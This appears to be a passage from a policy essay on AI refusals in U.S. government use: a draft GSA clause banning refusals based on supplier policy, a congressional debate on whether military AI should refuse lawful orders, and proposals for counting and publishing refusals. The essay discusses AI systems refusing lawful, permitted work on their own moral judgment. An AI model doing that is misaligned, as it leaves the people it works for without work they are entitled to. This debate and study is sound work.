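Developers face pressure to reduce refusals even if declined instructions are not published. In March 2026 GSA, the government's technology buyer, released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, under which an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". The clause would also let the government test models against its own benchmarks without disclosing the tests. An agency could use such tests to find the supplier whose model refused least.

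Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the draft's ban on refusals as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The draft also gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". A civil rights coalition said this left "a critical governance gap" (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). GSA dropped the licence in a narrower version in June (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026), but kept the ban on refusals (Ramsden and Loring, *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts the Problem to Implementation*, 2026).

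The clause does not require suppliers to retrain their models, but Ramsden and Loring doubt that many could comply without doing so. They advise contractors to document cases in which a model declines a government query, as evidence for comments on the rule and for their own defence. Suppliers might therefore start keeping records of refusals to use in disputes with the government. However, the March draft makes prompts and answers the government's property, so a contractor could not simply publish these records.

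### Should government AI refuse lawful orders at all?

Some people think a government's AI should carry out any lawful order, even one its training leads it to treat as immoral. At a House Oversight subcommittee's roundtable on AI on 16 April 2026, the Republican congressman John McGuire worried that a model's conclusion about "moral" behaviour could stop American forces from taking lethal action. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports the discussion. On McGuire's view, such a refusal is a fault in a weapon, and publicity might win the developer praise for a model that had left soldiers without support.

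This view has considerable merit, even apart from the democratic objection to companies overruling elected governments. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can face a court martial, which discourages refusals on a whim, but an AI system faces nothing similar. A model that misjudges a type of order may also refuse it everywhere at once, while one soldier's refusal affects one unit. If the military published such refusals, an enemy could learn how to provoke them, perhaps by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck.

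The objection applies only to lawful orders, so it does not cover the aide's request, which broke a specific law. Even GSA's clause bars only refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies. A refusal based on the tax code seems to fall outside the clause, although the agency would decide first which kind of refusal it was.

People who consider moral refusals a fault also have a reason to want them counted. If models were blocking lawful operations, Congress would need to know how often and which suppliers were responsible. At the roundtable, the law professor Spencer Overton told members that their constituents expected them, not companies, to provide protection. Counting refusals that cite a law separately from those that cite a developer's policy would serve both camps, because the first kind would point to officials who may have exceeded their powers and the second to models that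 may have done so. The text of both kinds of refusal by combat systems would have to stay with the classified committees, for the reason that the red cross illustrates.

### A published refusal and a resignation letter

An official who resigns in protest decides whether to tell the public about an order. The official can leave out secret details and explain why an innocent-sounding instruction was improper. Reporters and legislators can then ask the official questions.

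A rule requiring publication would not depend on anyone's courage. It would also prevent selective accounts like the one Richardson gave in 1973, because readers would see the aide's own words. But a log entry has no author who can explain that the aide was passing on the president's wishes or only testing whether the agent would refuse.

An official who mistakenly resigns over a lawful order loses their own job, but if an AI system mistakenly refuses a lawful order and the government publishes that order under the requester's name, the requester suffers for the system's mistake. The requester should therefore be able to answer before publication, as a newspaper would normally allow, and the government should print the answer with the refusal. To answer, the aide would have to explain to the donors why the White House wanted them audited.
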